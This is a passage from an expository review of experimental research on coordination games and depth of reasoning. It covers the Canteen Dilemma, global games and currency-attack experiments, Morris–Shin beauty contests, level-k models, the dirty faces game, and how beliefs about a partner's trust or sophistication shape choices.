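Players' choices alone can't show how deeply they reasoned, because the canteen was the best response to what most people did. A player who fully understood the chain but expected a typical colleague would have chosen the canteen at 8:40, just like a player who mistook depth 1 for common knowledge. Bolander and colleagues raise the possibility that people have a vague idea of the benefits of always choosing the office but don't believe that their colleague will reason the same way. The student who played white on a 4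 is an example.

But doubt about the partner doesn't explain why most players at 8:40 were too certain, since it should have made them less certain. It also doesn't explain the answers about a safe time, because that question let people agree on a time with the colleague beforehand. Someone who understood the chain and merely distrusted the colleague would have had no reason to name 8:30, because a pair that agrees on 8:30 still miscoordinates when one arrives at 8:30 and the other at 8:40.

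The 89 per cent who claimed common knowledge at 8:10 are weaker evidence, since they may have used the term loosely, as Bolander and colleagues accept. Philosophers have also defended a looser sense of the idea. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) discusses an example of Lederman's that is similar to the wall that Alice and Bob judged by eye. Roman and Columba are on a game show and can both see a sailboat with a mast 300 centimetres tall. Each wins $1,000 if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 centimetres, but anyone who presses alone pays $100.

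Their eyesight is imprecise, so the minimum height they can be sure of falls with each layer of knowledge and eventually drops below 100 centimetres. They therefore don't have common knowledge, in the strict sense, that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres. Yet it seems absurd to deny that its height is public.

Bozdag and Roy resolve this with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. The scene in front of Roman and Columba gives each a reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres, a reason to believe that the other has such a reason, and so on without end. A reason to believe something doesn't have to rule out every alternative, so these reasons can exist even where strict common knowledge fails.

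A player at 8:10 might mean something like this by "common knowledge". The chain from 8:10 to 9:00 has five steps, each with even odds, so "he might think that I might think" has a probability of only 1 in 32 over the whole chain. But Lewis's account needs something that both people can see they share, such as the stage with the boat on it. Ines and Tom have only their private arrival times, which the rules tell them are different. A loose sense of the term may explain why people said yes, but it doesn't explain their answers about a safe time or the misplaced certainty at 8:40, and it doesn't make the canteen safe.

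Confusion about the rules could also have contributed. The penalties are complicated, and the online workers had four minutes to read the instructions, although the rules stayed on the screen during each round. Robin Engelhardt, one of the experimenters, told the students in the card game that some online players had wondered whether their partners had received the same rules. Those players would have had good reason to doubt what their partners would do.

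People who misunderstood the basic rules should have made mistakes at every arrival time, but nearly everyone chose the office at 9:00 and the canteen at 8:10. The card players sat in the same room, and those who were asked believed that their partners had the same rules, yet the players still placed their limits at 6 or 7. Confusion more likely increased people's losses, since a player who didn't understand the penalty for misplaced certainty could have lost nearly everything in one round.

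### Why people who are told their depth behave differently

At 8:40, 90 per cent of players chose the joint project. Bakers who learned the price privately from a messenger had the same depth of knowledge as the 8:40 players, but only about 15 per cent of them chose it, and 39 per cent did in the replication.

Bolander and colleagues think that the two kinds of experiment test different abilities. In the earlier studies, the experimenters told participants what their partner knew, and most of these descriptions stopped after two or three layers because longer ones become incomprehensible. Those studies show that people recognise common knowledge when they have it. The Canteen Dilemma tests whether people refrain from inferring common knowledge when they don't have it. The baker in the earlier studies is told that the messenger hasn't told the butcher, whereas a player who arrives at 8:40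 has to notice unaided that a colleague who arrived at 8:50 would be worried about 9:00.

This is plausible, but the payoffs could also produce much of the gap. A baker who makes dinner rolls earns a sure profit whatever the butcher does, while a player who goes to the office at 8:40 will probably miss a colleague in the canteen and be penalized. The partners also differ, since a butcher who hasn't heard the price has no reason to make hot dogs, whereas a colleague who arrives at 8:50 goes to the canteen half the time.

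Experimenters could test the two explanations against each other by keeping the Canteen Dilemma's payoffs the same and telling a random half of the players, each time they arrive, what their colleague might be unsure about. If players normally overlook the missing layer, those who are told should become less certain at 8:40. Their choices might not change, since the canteen would still be the best response to a colleague who usually goes there.

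## Games with noisy private signals

In the Canteen Dilemma, players know their own arrival times exactly and have to guess their colleague's. Economists more often study a slightly different case, *global games*, in which each player has an inaccurate estimate of how good the joint project is. The name comes from work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in the early 1990s. In theory, even tiny errors in the estimates are enough to determine what everyone will do.

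### Attacking a currency

The standard example is an attack on a currency. A central bank promises to keep its currency at a fixed exchange rate. Traders can pay a fee to sell the currency, betting that the bank will break its promise. If enough of them sell, the bank abandons the fixed rate and the sellers make a profit. Otherwise, they lose the fee. The weaker the economy, the fewer sellers are needed and the more each of them gains.

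Suppose traders are deciding whether to sell a currency, and all of them can see the state of the economy. If it is good, selling is never profitable. If it is very bad, a trader can profit by selling alone. In between, the traders are in a stag hunt, where selling is profitable only if enough others sell, so there are two equilibria: everybody sells or nobody does. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that there can be just one equilibrium if each trader has only a private estimate of the state. Some economists concluded that public announcements might make currency crises harder to predict, because they bring back the second equilibrium.

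### How a little noise selects one cut-off

A version of Ines and Tom's stag hunt shows how this works. Playing safe earns 5. Joining earns the value of the project if both players join or if the value is more than 20, and nothing otherwise. The value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, and each player sees an estimate that is wrong by up to 1 in either direction.

If both players could see the exact value, they would play safe below 5 and join above 20. Between 5 and 20, both playing safe and both joining would be equilibria.

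1. If Ines's estimate is below 5, she plays safe, because the project is worth less than 5 on average even if Tom joins. Tom does the same.
2. If her estimate is exactly 5, Tom's is as likely to be below 5 as above it, so there is at least an even chance that he plays safe. Joining is then worth less than 3 to her, and she plays safe. The same holds for estimates up to about 5.9.
3. Tom can work this out and also plays safe up to 5.9, so Ines shouldn't join just above 5.9 either. Repeating the argument moves the boundary to 6.5, then 6.9, then 7.3.

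The boundary stops moving just below 10, where the project is worth about twice the safe payoff and a roughly even chance that Tom joins is enough to make joining worthwhile. The same argument also works downwards from 20, where joining is better whatever the partner does, and it stops at the same place. This leaves only one cut-off, at about 9.7, which moves closer to 10 as the errors get smaller.

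The same kind of induction keeps both players at home in the electronic mail game, but here it starts from both ends. It also takes many steps. Four steps from the bottom reach only 7.3, and smaller errors make each step shorter. People who take only one or two steps would not reach 10 this way.

### Choosing A or B in Frankfurt and Barcelona

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, turned the currency attack into an experiment. They described it in more detail in an earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001). Fifteen students at a time chose between A and B on computers, and the instructions never mentioned currencies. A paid a certain 20 or 50 points, depending on the stage of the session. B paid *Y* points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise, where *Y* was a random number from 10 to 90. In most sessions the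 number of people needed was

15 × (80 − *Y*) / 60

rounded up, so B needed nine people at *Y* = 44 and five at *Y* = 60. In the other four sessions the divisor was 100, which made B easier.

In 13 sessions everyone saw *Y*, and in 12 each person saw a private estimate within 10 of it. The students made ten choices in each of 16 rounds, with the numbers in random order to avoid suggesting a cut-off. After each round they learned the true numbers and how many people had chosen B. The 345 students earned between 14 and 22 euros on average, depending on the session.

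With a safe payoff of 20 and the harder version of B, the predicted cut-off is 44 when the errors are tiny. In theory, a player exactly at the cut-off should think that every number of other people choosing B, from 0 to 14, is equally likely. At 44, B succeeds only if at least eight others choose it, which has a probability of 7/15, so B is worth 44 × 7/15 ≈ 20.5, slightly more than the safe payoff. Just below 44, B needs nine others and is worth only 17.6, less than the safe payoff. With errors as large as 10, the predicted cut-off is 41.8.

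Nearly everyone used a cut-off. In 92 per cent of cases, a student's ten choices in a round fitted a cut-off that never involved an obviously inferior choice. About 11 students in 15 chose this way at first, and at least 13 did by the last four rounds of every session. The share was about the same whether or not people saw *Y* itself. The theory doesn't require cut-offs when *Y* is public, but a cut-off is the best response both to people who use cut-offs and to people who choose at random.

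The average cut-offs, estimated from the last four rounds of each stage, were as follows.

| Safe payoff | B | Everyone sees *Y* | Private estimates | Equilibrium with private estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | easier | 26.3 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| 20 | harder | 37.8 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| 50 | easier | 53.0 | 55.2 | 61.0 |
| 50 | harder | 52.6 | 57.0 | 66.0 |

When everyone saw *Y*, people chose B at slightly lower numbers. A regression in Heinemann's slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, estimates the difference at 3.6 after controlling for other differences between sessions. The public cut-offs fell between the best equilibrium for the players, which is to choose B whenever *Y* is above the safe payoff, and the one predicted when private signals have tiny errors. Public information made attacks slightly more likely, but the public cut-offs varied no more from session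 to session than the private ones did, so the experiment did not support the worry that public information makes attacks unpredictable.

In *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Ioannou and Makris (2019) also found that private noise had little effect. Their online participants could pay a fee for a chance at a larger sum, which they received only if enough others also paid. About half paid, whether everyone knew the size of the sum or each had a private estimate of it. Uncertainty about the number of players had a much larger effect, leading the great majority to keep their money.

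### Limited depth in the attack game

Heinemann and colleagues thought that limited reasoning and doubt about what others would do explained most of their results. They found that the cut-offs in the public sessions were close to the best response of someone who expects each of the others to choose B with probability two thirds, which would give cut-offs of 23.5, 40, 50 and 52 in the four versions. In the level-k model, this person is a level-1 player who believes that level-0 players choose B two thirds of the time. Heinemann and colleagues picked two thirds after seeing the data, so the fit is more a description of the results than a test of the model. No single probability fitted the private sessions.

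Kneeland (2016), in *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, argues that limited depth explains the cut-offs, the way they respond to payoffs, and the differences between public and private information. Equilibrium, she argues, mispredicts how the two kinds of information help people coordinate. Ines and Tom's game shows how limited depth could produce the pattern. Suppose that level-0 players join two times in three. A level-1 player joins when two thirds of the project's value is more than 5, which gives a cut-off of 7.5. The higher levels then choose these cut-offs:

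| Level | Both see the value | Estimates wrong by up to 1 | Estimates wrong by up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Equilibrium | anything from 5 to 20 | 9.7 | 9.3 |

When both see the value, a level-2 Ines knows exactly when a level-1 Tom will join, so she joins at the same values. When she has only an estimate and it is 7.5, there is an even chance that Tom's is lower and he plays safe, so she joins only at a slightly higher estimate. Private noise raises the cut-offs a little, but they stay well below the equilibrium. Three of the four rows of the experimental results fit this pattern. In the fourth, the average cut-off with private signals matched the equilibrium almost exactly.

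Equilibrium analysis doesn't explain why people with public information settle on similar cut-offs across sessions, or why these cut-offs are lower than those with private information. But the level-k account only works if level-0 players attack fairly often. If they tossed a coin, Ines's cut-off at level 1 would be 10, about the same as in equilibrium, and a low level of reasoning would look like a very high one. Helland, Iachan and colleagues, in *Information quality and regime change*, give this as one reason for Kneeland's assumption that level-0 players attack more than half the time.

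### More precise estimates

The last two columns of the table suggest a sharper test, because raising the maximum error from 1 to 2 lowers the equilibrium cut-off but raises the cut-offs of players at levels 2 to 4.

The equilibrium cut-off falls as estimates become less precise because success is worth more when the project is better, while the loss from failure is always the same. A less precise estimate leaves more room for the project to be much better than it looks, and if it is much worse, it would probably have failed anyway. Lower-level players are affected more by uncertainty about their partner's estimate. When estimates are less precise, a level-2 player can be less sure that a level-1 partner saw a number above the cut-off.

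Helland and colleagues tested this with 160 students in Oslo, using groups of ten, a safe payoff of 20 and the harder version of B. Half the groups had estimates within 10 of the true number, and the other half within 20. They focused on the first round, before people had any feedback.

| | Errors up to 10 | Errors up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium cut-off | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Average cut-off in round 1 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
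| Average from the fitted level-k model | 34.8 | 40.2 |

People with more precise estimates chose B at lower numbers, the opposite of what the theory predicts. With only eight groups on each side, the evidence for a difference in this direction is modest (one-sided p = 0.08). The evidence against the predicted difference of 3.6 in the other direction is somewhat stronger (p = 0.03). Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino found the same reversal in a two-player game. They suppose that people who are less sure about the project also become more pessimistic about their partners, an explanation that doesn't use levels of reasoning.

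Helland and colleagues fitted a level-k model in which level-1 players expect everyone else to choose B. They classed 22 per cent of people as level 1, 56 per cent as level 2 and 22 per cent as equilibrium players. The level-2 players produce the reversal, because their cut-off is 33.8 with precise estimates and 42.7 with imprecise ones, while the cut-offs of the other two types hardly change.

These shares are not robust. Low-level players who expect everyone to choose B are very bold, so Helland and colleagues assumed that people dislike risk, which raises all the cut-offs. Without that assumption, the model classes 71 per cent of the same people as equilibrium players. The fitted error rate is also 0.94, although a player who makes an error in the model is still more likely to make the choice that pays better for their level. The model therefore explains the direction of the effect better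 than it identifies anyone's level.

### Close to the truth and close to each other

In the attack game, players choose A or B, so it takes many choices to locate a player's cut-off. In Morris and Shin's 2002 game, players choose a number instead, and each number shows how much weight a player gives to public and private information. Suppose Ines and Tom each estimate some quantity. They lose money for being far from the truth and for being far from each other. The coordination weight *r*, from 0 to 1, sets how much the second loss matters. Both see the same public signal, and each also sees a private signal as precise as the public one.

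Ines's best choice is

(1 − *r*) × (her estimate of the truth) + *r* × (what she expects Tom to choose).

Since the signals are equally precise, her estimate of the truth is halfway between them. If *r* is 0, she puts a weight of one half on her private signal and one half on the public one. If *r* is higher, she has to predict Tom's choice. She knows his public signal, because it is also hers, but her best guess of his private signal is just her estimate of the truth, which is half her own private signal and half the public one. So if Tom puts weight *w* on his private signal, her expectation of his choice puts only *w*/2 on hers. Her own best weight is therefore

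*w*(next) = (1 − *r*)/2 + (*r*/2) × *w*.

With *r* = 0.5, this is 0.25 + 0.25*w*. Someone who ignores the partner uses a weight of 0.5. The next weights are 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, then 0.25 + 0.094 = 0.344, then 0.336. The equilibrium is the weight that the formula returns unchanged, (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*), or 0.333. Each step removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the equilibrium.

The two main experiments on this game number the steps differently.

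| Weight on the private signal (*r* = 0.5) | Cornand and Heinemann | Shapiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | level 1 | level 0 |
| 0.375 | level 2 | level 1 |
| 0.344 | level 3 | level 2 |
| 0.333 | equilibrium | equilibrium |

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, call a player who ignores what the partner does level 1. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, treat the same behaviour as non-strategic and call it level 0. Comparing the labels directly would therefore make Cornand and Heinemann's participants look one step more sophisticated than they were.

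### Between the first step and the second

Cornand and Heinemann had 288 students in Strasbourg play in pairs, with a new random partner each round. Both signals were within 10 of the true value. In the table, the first observed figure comes from their standard sessions and the second from control sessions, in which the students did the tasks in a different order.

| *r* | Ignoring the partner | One step | Equilibrium | Observed, second half |
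|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.429 | 0.478 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.440 and 0.464 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.226 and 0.176 |

When *r* was 0, people weighted the signals about equally, so they could combine them correctly when the partner didn't matter. With *r* at 0.25 or 0.5, they put more weight on the public signal than on the private one, but less than equilibrium requires, and practice didn't move them towards equilibrium. Cornand and Heinemann describe this as closer to their level 2 than to equilibrium, but most groups were between their levels 1 and 2, and the average weight on the private signal, 0.464, is closer to level 1. If half of a group ignored the partner and half took one step of reasoning, the average would be about 0.44.

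Another possibility is that people misjudge what the partner knows. To test this, Cornand and Heinemann asked students to estimate the truth and also to predict the partner's estimate. The prediction should put a weight of 0.25 on one's own private signal. Students who answered near the start of the session gave it a weight of 0.43 on average, almost as much as the 0.51 in their own estimates. They seem to have partly overlooked that the partner hadn't seen their signal, which resembles the curse of knowledge. Those who answered at the end, after 40 rounds in which the partner's choice mattered, gave it 0.28.

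Cornand and Heinemann then calculated the weight that people who make this mistake about their partner's information would put on the private signal if they reasoned without limit. The actual weight was higher in 22 of the 24 groups, so the mistake explains only part of the gap. Correcting for it also increases the measured depth of reasoning, because someone who makes the mistake needs more steps to arrive at the same weight.

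Morris and Shin used this game to argue that a more precise public announcement can do harm, because people rely on it too heavily in order to match each other. Cornand and Heinemann show that in the same model, greater precision never does harm if everyone reasons at level 2, as they define it.

### When the signal is private

Shapiro and colleagues looked at individuals instead of group averages. Sixty students in Charlotte, North Carolina, played in groups of four for 60 rounds, with *r* changing every ten rounds from 0.15 up to 0.95. Some saw one public and one private signal, and others saw two public signals. They counted a person as following a level if, on average over five rounds, the person's choices were closer to that level's prediction than to any other level's and differed from it by no more than a tenth of the distance between the two signals.

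Two of the treatments are unusually easy to compare because each level of reasoning predicts the same weights in both. In one, people had a private signal and tried to match the others' average choice. In the other, all signals were public and people tried to match half of the average. Halving the target has the same effect on the weights as having to guess the others' signals. With *r* = 0.95, the predicted weights on the signal that differs are 0.5, 0.26, 0.15 and 0.10 for levels 0 to 3, and 0.05 in equilibrium, which are far enough apart to distinguish.

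At *r* = 0.95, 91 per cent of people in the public treatment followed one of the levels or the equilibrium, compared with 21 per cent in the private treatment. When Shapiro and colleagues fitted the level-k model, it left 15 per cent of the public choices and 78 per cent of the private ones unexplained. The groups were small, with 17 and 19 people, but the gap is very large.

People may reason badly about their partner's private signal, or not reason about it at all. Shapiro and colleagues call a player *naive* if they assume that the others have the same private signal as they do. In their private treatments, more people fitted the naive versions of the levels than the correct ones. In the treatment where people matched the full average, a naive player puts a weight of 0.5 on the private signal after any number of reasoning steps, because they expect everyone else to see the same two numbers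 and choose the midpoint, which gives them no reason to move away from it. A weight of 0.5 can therefore come from a person who ignores the others or from a naive person who reasons about them without limit.

People also rarely followed a level of reasoning unless coordination mattered a great deal. At *r* = 0.5, the value in Cornand and Heinemann's main treatment, only 18 per cent of people in the public treatment and 13 per cent in the private one did so.

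### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging. In Shapiro and colleagues' private treatment at *r* = 0.5, the average weight was within about 0.02 of equilibrium, but a typical choice was about 0.40 away from it. Someone who saw only the average would have concluded that these students reasoned almost perfectly. Similarly, a group average near 0.375 doesn't show that anyone took exactly one step of reasoning. Cornand and Heinemann also found that individuals' weights varied a lot.

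Cornand and Heinemann also used pairs and told students how the computer drew the signals. Shapiro and colleagues used groups of four and explained the signals only in words, which may have made other players' private signals harder to think about.

In this game, it is hard to infer even a careful player's level of reasoning from their choices. In Cornand and Heinemann's experiment at *r* = 0.5, the two signals were about 7 points apart on average. A player at level 2, as they define it, therefore chose a number only about 0.3 away from the equilibrium choice. At level 3 the difference was about 0.07, which is smaller than the 0.1 steps in which students could enter their answers.

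People also had little financial incentive to reason further. Under the experiment's payoff formula, a level-2 student whose partner played the equilibrium lost about 0.2 points a round out of a possible 200, or less than a tenth of a cent. A student who ignored the partner lost about 3.7 points, or roughly one cent. These data can show that people respond to the partner less than they should, but not whether someone stops after one step or takes ten.

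The levels are furthest apart at *r* = 1, where only matching counts and the weight on the private signal falls from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.062 as the level rises. People put less weight on their private signals there, but not necessarily because they reason more deeply. In the control sessions, 61 per cent of choices exactly equalled the public signal, which means zero weight on the private signal, and a few steps down from 0.5 don't reach zero. Players can get there more easily by noticing that the public signal is the one number they can both see, much as De Freitas and colleagues think people recognise common knowledge without counting its layers.

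## What a measured level shows

Researchers report that someone reasons two levels deep when the person's choice matches the result of starting from an assumed rule and taking the best response twice. This number can mislead because the person may have started from a different rule, may be able to reason further but doubt that the partner will, or may not have reasoned in steps at all.

Most experiments that try to distinguish these possibilities use games in which everyone knows the payoffs. The dirty faces game has hidden information, but it doesn't reward players for matching. These experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about coordination games with hidden information.

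### Where the counting starts

Level-0 players don't reason strategically. In the electronic mail game, a level-1 player who has heard from the partner goes to the cinema if level-0 players always go, and stays at home if they toss a coin. Researchers usually have to assume one rule or the other, but Wang and colleagues tried to observe what people expected level-0 players to do. Students in their experiment had to persuade a teammate with a written message, which gave them a reason to explain how they had arrived at their proposal. Research assistants read the messages and noted this expectation, along with the lowest and highest levels that fit each message.

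In the number game, 35 of the 72 students mentioned such a starting point, and these averaged 57.6. The eleven students whom the assistants placed at level 0 proposed 49.8 on average. The difference is not statistically significant, though both groups are small. Starting from 57.6 instead of 50 raises the level-1 guess from 33 to 38 and the level-2 guess from 22 to 26, which would rarely change anyone's level by more than one. Students' levels were about as uncertain from their messages. For 31 students, the lowest level that fitted the message was 1, but the assistants could place only ten of them at exactly level 1, and 16 others might have been at level 2.

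The level-0 rule matters much more in the 11–20 game. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A level-0 player presumably takes 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18, and so on. Goeree, Louis and Zhang put the amounts in a row of boxes in this order:

19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 20

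One version of the game gave the bonus to a player who picked the box immediately to the left of the other player's. In this version, level 1 picks 11, level 2 picks 12, and level 9 picks 19. But most people picked 19 or 20, including 47 of Wang and colleagues' 72 students.

Hardly anyone takes nine steps of reasoning, so the starting rule is probably wrong. Of the 31 students whom the assistants placed at level 0, only 12 chose 20, while eight chose 19 and the rest were spread over the lower amounts. Against such players, picking 11 earns 11 + (12/31) × 20 = 18.7 on average, which is less than the 20 guaranteed by picking 20. Wang and colleagues calculate that the best response to these students is 19, and the best response to 19 is 20. A choice of 19 can therefore be level 9 or level 1, depending on what level-0 players do.

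However, a level-1 player responds to what they *believe* level-0 players do, and the students' beliefs differed from the facts. The 21 students who described a level-0 player put 70 per cent of the weight on 20. Picking 11 beats a sure 20 whenever the other player has a more than 45 per cent chance of taking 20, and at 70 per cent it earns 25 on average. A level-1 student with the average belief should still have picked 11. Many students may simply have wanted a high amount for certain, since 34 of the 47 who chose 19 or 20 mentioned securing a safe payoff.

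Neither of these is a coordination game, and neither has hidden information. *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (Van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) used the same message method with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg, in games where two teams earned money only if they chose the same option, again without hidden information. When matching on X or Y paid both teams 5 units, nearly everyone who described a level-0 player expected that player to choose X because of its label. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that one team got 5.1 from matching on Y and the other got 5.1 from matching on X. Most people now expected a level-0 player to go for the higher payoff, although the difference was worth four euro cents.

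The players whom their assistants placed at level 0 didn't quite do this. In the three X–Y games with unequal payoffs, 25 of the 30 players on the team that earned more from X chose X, but only 11 of the 17 on the other team chose Y. The label X still attracted some people who would have earned more from Y. So even in very similar coordination games, researchers can't assume that a level-0 rule from one game applies to the next, or that players know the rule.

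### Whether people can reason further

In the dirty faces game, each player has a type, X or O, and sees everyone's type except their own. The experimenter announces that there is at least one X. In each turn, every player says "I am an X", "I am an O" or "I don't know", and everyone then sees all the answers.

Suppose Ines and Tom are the only two players and both are X. Ines sees that Tom is an X. If she were an O, Tom would see no X and would know at once from the announcement that he was an X. But he says he doesn't know, so she must be an X too, and she can say so in the second turn. Each of them already sees an X, but the announcement makes the presence of an X common knowledge, and without that Ines could learn nothing from Tom's answer. A player who sees two Xs needs three steps, and each further X adds one more.

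Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, used this game to separate ability from doubts about other people. Their 269 participants in Leipzig played in groups of four to six. A correct answer earned a lottery ticket for 50 cents, and each "I don't know" before it lowered the chance of winning by five percentage points. Participants who never committed to an answer got a ticket with a 60 per cent chance of winning, so they had no incentive to guess.

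Everyone played one version with other participants and one with a computer program. They knew that the program reasoned correctly and that it assumed they did too. Someone who failed with people might have doubted their partners' answers, but they had no reason to doubt the program's. If such doubts hold people back, they should do better with the program.

They did not do clearly better. The cleanest comparison uses only the version each person played first, because practice helped. These are the shares of people who solved the puzzle when their own type was X.

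| Xs the player sees | Steps needed | With the program | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | 81% |
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 11% | 9% |
| 3 | 4 | 7% | 0% |

Over all rounds, and controlling for difficulty and practice, whether people played with the program or with each other made no significant difference. With the program, 64 per cent of participants could reliably take only one step, 25 per cent two, and about 7 per cent three or four, which looks like a low limit on ability.

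People did no worse with other participants than with the program, even though the participants were worse partners. Of those who saw no X, and so could be certain that they were an X themselves, 22 per cent failed to say so at once. Grehl and Tutić suspect that they wanted to trick the others. In the next turn, 71 of the 92 co-players in these groups wrongly announced that they were an X. Those 71 had reasoned correctly from what they saw, but had wrongly trusted their partner to announce an X when certain of it.

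The same people also played a race game against the program. Players take turns adding a small number to a total, and whoever reaches the target wins. The participant always started in a position from which correct play wins whatever the program does, so beliefs about the opponent don't matter. Eighty-seven per cent of people reliably won games that took up to two correct decisions but not those that took three. Another 6 per cent managed three, and nobody managed four. People who won more of these games also did better in the dirty faces game, as one would expect if both games draw on a general ability to reason in steps.

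Grehl and Tutić warn that the result may not carry over to other games, because the dirty faces game may be too hard for beginners to start thinking about their partners' reasoning. Players who can't take the second step of reasoning can't make use of a belief about whether their partners can. In a stag hunt, by contrast, everyone can consider whether their partner is likely to join, and doubt is enough to make them play safe.

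If a level measured only ability, people should also have about the same level in every game. Wang and colleagues found no correlation between their students' choices in the number game and in the rearranged 11–20 game (−0.02). The levels they read from the students' messages had a weak, marginally significant correlation of about 0.26. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen, Fong and Lin in which people's levels were more stable across games when they played robots whose level they knew. This suggests that some of the variation comes from changing beliefs about human opponents.

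Ability could still be a tighter limit in coordination games than the Leipzig figures imply. In the dirty faces game, extra time helped people only in the turn when the others' answers had already given them enough information to work out their type. Time spent earlier, when they could only have thought ahead ("if he says he doesn't know, then I…"), didn't help. In a coordination game with a single choice, such as one round of the Canteen Dilemma, players hear no answers before choosing, so they can only think ahead.

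### What people believe about the partner

Experimenters can show that beliefs matter by changing what a player thinks of the partner while keeping the game the same. Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, did this in a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. Joining paid 150 Swedish kronor if both players joined and nothing otherwise, while playing safe paid 100, so joining had the higher expected payoff if the chance that the partner would join was above two-thirds.

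In one experiment, 234 students in Stockholm first answered four questions about how much people in general can be trusted. The experimenters labelled the higher-scoring half "high trusters" and the others "low trusters". In some rounds players learned their partner's label, and in others they learned that their partner had seen theirs. In a second experiment, 104 students were given labels that they knew were random, and each played with both labels. The table gives the percentage who joined with a "high" label, followed by the percentage who joined with a "low" one.

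| Whose label varies | Labels from answers | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's | 58 and 31 | 67 and 27 |
| One's own, and the partner knows it | 52 and 31 | 59 and 25 |
| One's own, and the player has no reason to think the partner knows it | 49 and 43 | 51 and 43 |

A player's own trust made little difference unless the partner knew about it. With the random labels, the same person played both ways, so neither ability nor personality can explain the change. Jansson and Eriksson conclude that people care both about how trusting the partner is and about how trusting the partner thinks *they* are.

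If the starting rule is that people act as their label suggests, someone who joins because the partner is a "high truster" takes one step of reasoning, and someone who joins because the partner has seen *their* "high" label takes two. But players may have used a shortcut. In the experiment with random labels, only labels that both players knew about made a large difference, and a word that both can see may simply suggest what to do, much like the loudspeaker in the butcher and baker game. This shortcut can't fully explain the results for labels based on answers, where 61 per cent joined with a "high" partner and 32 per cent with a "low" one even when they didn't know whether the partner had learned anything.

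Players always knew the payoffs, so the only thing hidden was a label. These results don't show how people reason about a partner who may not know whether the project is good.

In *Which Expectations to Follow*, Neumann, Bengart and Vogt (2023) had 142 participants in Magdeburg play one stag hunt with no hidden information. Joining was worthwhile if the partner was more than 65 per cent likely to join. Each participant also estimated how likely the partner was to join and how likely the partner thought the participant was to join, and earned more for accurate answers.

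Eighty-three per cent joined. People reported two beliefs, one about what their partner would do and one about what their partner believed. The median joiner gave both a probability of 90 per cent, while the median person who played safe gave both 40 per cent. What people thought their partner believed predicted their choices somewhat better than what they thought their partner would do, with scores of 0.51 and 0.38 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Willingness to take risks, measured with lotteries, had no significant direct effect on the choice.

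A player's earnings depend on what the partner does, and the partner's beliefs matter only through that, so it would be surprising if beliefs about those beliefs mattered more than beliefs about the partner's action. The two answers had a correlation of 0.81, and only 24 people played safe, so the data can't separate the effects of the two beliefs well. Neumann and colleagues also didn't manipulate the beliefs, so some people may have first decided to join and then assumed that the partner would expect it.

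Beliefs about the partner's reasoning differ from beliefs about the partner's trust. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022), in *Coordination and Sophistication*, gave students in Barcelona a test of strategic reasoning and told the best and worst performers which group they were in. The 106 "high" and 43 "low" students then played the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go to the same concert but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they chose the same concert, the player who preferred it earned 70 points (51 in another version) and the other earned 50. If they chose differently, both earned nothing. Everyone knew the payoffs and both players' labels.

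Their theory is that people stop thinking when a further step isn't worth the effort. Someone who plans to give way could gain up to 70 points by changing their mind, but someone who plans to insist on their favourite could gain at most 50. People are therefore more likely to stop thinking when they plan to insist. A player who believes the partner is less sophisticated expects the partner to insist, and so gives way. Two players who think they are equally sophisticated both insist and fail to coordinate.

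| Share insisting on their own favourite | Partner labelled high | Partner labelled low |
|---|---|---|
| High-label players, 51 points | 54% | 35% |
| High-label players, 70 points | 68% | 37% |
| Low-label players, 51 points | 63% | 53% |
| Low-label players, 70 points | 60% | 60% |

As the theory predicts, high-label players gave way more often to low-label partners, and low-label players treated both kinds of partner about the same. When a high-label player met a low-label player in the 70-point version, the pair would match on the low player's favourite 38 per cent of the time and on the high player's 15 per cent of the time. The low player would average about 34 points and the high player 29, so a reputation for being clever is a disadvantage here.

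Having different labels helped pairs match only slightly. Counting both ways of matching, mixed pairs would match 53 to 54 per cent of the time and pairs with the same label 44 to 50 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for two people tossing coins. The labels had a larger effect on which player got the outcome they preferred.

Alaoui and colleagues also tried a game in which their theory predicts the opposite, that high-label players should insist more against low-label partners. Without this test, the earlier results could be explained by people letting the weaker player have their way. The share insisting rose only from 23 to 25 per cent where the theory made a prediction, which could easily be chance. It rose from 19 to 35 per cent at a payoff where the theory made no prediction. The results count against a general habit of giving way to the weaker player, but they are weak evidence for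 the theory.

In the Barcelona stag hunt, the label made little difference. Between 74 and 88 per cent of players joined in every combination of labels and payoffs, and the largest gap between partners with different labels was 14 points. The trust labels in Stockholm moved choices by 27 to 40 points. The two games had different payoffs, and joining was so common in Barcelona that it had little room to rise. The contrast still makes sense, because in a stag hunt it matters whether the partner will join, and a clever partner isn't obviously more likely to join than a less clever one.

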